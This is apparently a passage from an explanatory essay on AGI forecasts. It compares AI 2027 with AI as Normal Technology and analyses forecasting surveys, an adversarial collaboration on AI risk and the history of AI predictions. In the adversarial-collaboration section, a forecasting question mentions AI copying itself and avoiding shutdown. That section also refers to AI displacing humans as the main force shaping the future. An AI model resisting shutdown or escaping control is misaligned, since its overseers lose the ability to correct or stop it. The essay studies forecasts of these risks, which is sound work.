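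On this reading, the dispute is largely about whether strong AGI is near and whether the idea makes sense at all. Critics also think the word "normal" understates the thesis. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change it likens to the Industrial Revolution. Few people living through such a change would call it normal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to distance themselves from people who treat AI as unlike anything before it.

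Narayanan and Kapoor make a more important concession in a footnote to their newsletter, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So even though they don't treat the research loop as the main dispute, evidence for it should shift their readers' views somewhat.

### Observations that could separate them before 2030

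Benchmark records won't help much in deciding between the two forecasts. Epoch AI notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match human workers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A single product launch shouldn't change many minds either. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled to gain supporters after people found GPT-5 disappointing, since their argument never relied on capabilities stalling.

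These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If AI 2027 is roughly right | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Climbs well past four times the old rate | Rises gradually |
| Software engineers at those companies | The company could do without them | They specify and supervise more of the work |
| Time from a capable model to routine use in high-stakes work | Shrinks sharply | Remains years or decades |
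| Productivity across the economy | Jumps soon after AI automates research | Improves slowly, at different times in different sectors |
| Forecasting elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests | AI far surpasses trained people | Trained people with simple tools keep up |

The pace of progress will probably give the earliest signal, since METR has already estimated it. If it climbed from two to four times the old rate during 2027, with no matching increase in staff or computing power, AI 2027's account of research would look largely correct. If it stayed near twice the old rate, AI 2027 would have to explain why the feedback loop started but did not continue.

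Even a fourfold increase wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the economy. Slow industries would have to speed up. Productivity statistics arrive late and reflect many causes, so a better test is how long particular products take to get from a successful trial to ordinary use. If AI that works without a doctor's signature went from trial to most hospitals in two years, a forecast of decades would start to look poor.

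A deliberate slowdown would make the two forecasts harder to judge. Suppose governments or companies hold back the most capable models in 2027 and research stays at twice its old pace. The condition for AI 2027's forecast would not have been met, so the result would not show whether its model was right. Forecasters who want to settle the argument should therefore record what companies held back, and for how long, as well as what they achieved.

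## What surveys reveal about why forecasters disagree

Seven people wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, and their disagreement might not be typical. Surveys and forecasting websites collect dates from many more people, and their median dates for general AI range from 2028 to 2050. That spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

### Different questions, different dates

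Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a text conversation, school mathematics and an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" question has harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and also requires the system to assemble a model car. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters for each question.

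The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding standard for AGI. The term means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked for the chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year in which they would agree.

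| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the weaker set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder tests and can build the model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every office occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
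| Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The word "every" makes the institute's standard very strict. If AI reaches the required level in 95% of office occupations by 2035 but takes until 2050 to reach it in the rest, the correct answer is 2050.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If it does, the experts' 50% and 75% points are 2050 and 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the two points puts this at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it shows that the experts' overall median is later than every date in the table.

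Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. The forecasters differ too, because Metaculus relies on volunteers while the institute recruits its panel. The institute's standard also isn't harder in every way, since an AI that excelled at all office work might still fail to build the model car that Metaculus requires.

Comparing answers to two wordings of the same question is a better way to measure the effect of a definition. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In that survey, the median date for AGI moved by 69 years when the question referred to "occupations" instead of "tasks". A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation, so the two dates should be close. Perhaps people who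 read "occupations" imagined employers actually replacing their staff, in which case some of the 69 years reflects their views on diffusion.

The post also describes a survey that the institute published in 2023 about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. One of the institute's researchers replied that this problem is specific to measuring very low probabilities. That is probably right, and AGI dates should be less sensitive to how the question is asked, but the AI Impacts result shows that they are sensitive to it too.

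Even the institute's article on AGI dates contains two definitions of AGI. The main text refers to the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A newspaper could quote either definition with the same date.

### How the expert panel works

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and chose 339: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The surveys are monthly and will run for at least three years, so the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent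 90.

The institute pays more for accurate forecasts. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by stating what they really believe. One common rule imposes a penalty of (1 − p)² if an event happens and p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is smallest at p = 0.7, so stating a higher or lower probability reduces their expected pay. But forecasters won't be paid for a forecast about 2050 for a long time, so the payments encourage honesty more in short-term forecasts than in forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

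Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people. For example, if two experts' forecasts for AGI centre on 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years, the variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The variance between them is also 100, because each centre is ten years from the average of 2045. If both experts centred their forecasts on 2045 instead, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 14 years to 10. Most of the uncertainty about AI would similarly remain if the experts surveyed stopped disagreeing.

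The experts still disagree widely. A quarter of them thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

People known for early forecasts are also uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He and the panel's median expert therefore consider many of the same years plausible, though they disagree widely about which are likely.

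### Reasons for expecting fast or slow change

Panel members often used similar evidence to argue for opposite conclusions in their written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments don't need to act when companies hold back models voluntarily.

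On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count under the definition because Anthropic had already released the models.

Many experts also disagree about what happens after AI becomes capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) concluded that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Assuming that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts forecast economic growth of around 4% a year, about twice the usual forecast but far below the explosive growth that some people expect from such a system. Two people can therefore agree on the date of AGI and still disagree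 by decades about when it will transform the economy.

The experts' software forecasts show a similar gap between a capability and its wider consequences. In spring 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, two decades before their date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028. Both dates may be too late, since METR had already measured a horizon of over three hours before the survey closed. But an expert who expects the delay to come from other occupations could move the software date several years earlier without moving the AGI date by as much.

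The average expert's view of AI's overall importance falls between those of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. The institute asks people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average expert gives a 35% chance to level 8, which matches Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred comparison to electricity, and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Over nine months, experts' average rating rose by 0.20 and superforecasters' by 0.39, which halved the difference between the two groups. Most individuals changed their rating by less than one level.

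### Two objections to the panel's wording

The institute's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted how the panel would vote at that point on which scenario fitted best. There was no "none of these" option, although even the slow scenario includes substantial progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.

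*A major flaw* calls the slow scenario an extremely aggressive minimum. Somebody who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable scenario, and the label "slow" might lead others to raise their forecasts. The institute's researcher replied that a stagnant world would match the slow scenario best, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply explains how to classify stagnation, but not whether the choice of scenarios influenced the answers. To find out, the institute would have to give some panel members a different set of scenarios.

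The scenarios also combine technologies that may advance at very different speeds. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its agents now come fairly close to the slow scenario's standard for software work, but that result isn't evidence about dishwashers. Two people who agree about each technology can therefore choose different scenarios if they give the technologies different weight.

The critic also points out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow", and the institute originally published these figures as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress. An expert who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who is sure that the panel will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid", even though this expert gives "rapid" no chance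 of winning a majority.

If we treat the answers as average expected shares, the chance that at least half the panel will choose "rapid" is between zero and 46%. The upper limit comes from a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses it and a 54% chance that nobody does, which gives an average share of 23%.

The institute's researcher defended the original method, arguing that predicting a vote gives the institute something definite to score when a question has no objective answer. But by 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The AGI question from 2026 avoids the problem because people estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

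### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Survey respondents rarely have to answer the people they disagree with. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

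The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. By the end, the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

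The participants also searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Such questions are hard to find because a forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, or 25. She will therefore probably become slightly more worried, because the event that would remove three-quarters of her worry is unlikely.

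One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Hugging Face break-in should concern a sceptic who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, though it doesn't by itself answer this question. AI's short-term economic effects and many advances in capability made little difference to either group, though people argue about them constantly.

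Much more of the gap came from beliefs about the long run. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, a category that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

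The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what humans had done to large mammals on most continents. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient and that the two groups disagreed about how well people could coordinate to regulate AI.

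The worried group also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more, and such chains magnify differences in the probabilities people give each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. A person who gives each a 72% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of about 20%. A person who gives each 26% gets about 0.12%. Their estimates differ by less than a factor of three at each step but by a factor of more than 160 in total.

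The project's figures exaggerate the usual disagreement because the organizers chose people with opposing views. 80,000 Hours reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The project was about risk rather than dates, so it doesn't directly explain why one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050. It does show that people can agree about a capability but disagree by centuries about when its consequences will follow.

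### Seventy years of AI forecasts

Many sceptics start from the history of AI, which they remember as a series of failed predictions. Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Open Philanthropy traced many of these predictions to their sources. Some were as bad as their reputation. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to take over scientific research would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had slipped by 16 years in eight years, as fast as the predicted date for fusion slipped in its worst decade.

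Other famous failures were less clear-cut. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but added in the same passage that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months.

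A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The median forecast, between 1992 and 2022, was too early, but many respondents were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. The next boom, in the 1980s, was mostly about programs that did one specialized job. One, which helped configure computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

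Collections of old forecasts can overrepresent particular groups. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed one in 2012 and found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This resembles the joke that fusion power is always decades away. However, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. Only five forecasts came from the early scientists, and only three dated from 1971 to 1992. The people who gathered the forecasts worked with an institute that had ties to the futurists, so they may have found their own network's forecasts most easily.

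Most early AI papers contain no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. If so, any collection of published forecasts would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The record shows that leading scientists can be badly wrong about their own field, but not how much to correct a forecast made today. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best early critic, didn't give a date. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the weaknesses of the methods then in use, but such an argument can show only that a method will fail, not how long researchers will need to find another.

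### Who works on AI, and who pays

Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, much earlier than most of the panel expects. Early predictions help these leaders' businesses because they need investors. But the leaders also see unreleased models, and they may have joined the industry because they already believed such AI was close.

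That last effect could be large even if everybody is honest. Suppose 10% of researchers expect AGI within ten years, and half of them take jobs at AI companies, as do 10% of the others. Then 36% of the companies' researchers expect it that soon. An outsider might conclude that working there had given people new information or distorted their judgement, although nobody had changed their mind.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. According to Murphy and colleagues, specialists in theoretical AI were more likely to respond to a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and also more likely to worry about AI's effects. Respondents to a 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than other researchers, and people with those characteristics were more optimistic about the timing of human-level AI.

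The institute's panel offers some evidence against the idea that forecasters disagree simply because their incentives differ. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. Industry staff were also the hardest to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the recruitment list took part (3.5%), compared with 11% of policy specialists. The institute's main conclusions stay the same after it adjusts for known characteristics of the people who didn't respond, but it can't adjust for their unknown opinions. The panel is therefore weak evidence of what researchers at the leading companies believe.

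Sceptics can have a stake too. Good Judgment, which supplied the panel's superforecasters, has a business built on human forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company complained that the institute had overstated its forecasters' confidence that AI would soon beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark. The company has a reason to play down such a result, just as the institute has a reason to attract attention to its benchmark. The full survey results don't depend on anybody's motives, so reading them would settle the matter.

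Much of this research also has the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which has long been concerned about the risks of advanced AI. It helped pay for the expert panel, paid for the adversarial collaboration and published Muehlhauser's review. That doesn't make the findings wrong. The panel's AGI date is later than most people worried about those risks would choose, and Narayanan co-wrote its founding paper. But a second panel with different funders and a different invitation list would be more useful than another survey of the same people.

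Neither superforecasters nor specialists have a clearly better record so far, so accuracy is not yet a better guide than motive to which group to believe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered subjects other than AI, and none could test forecasts for 2050.
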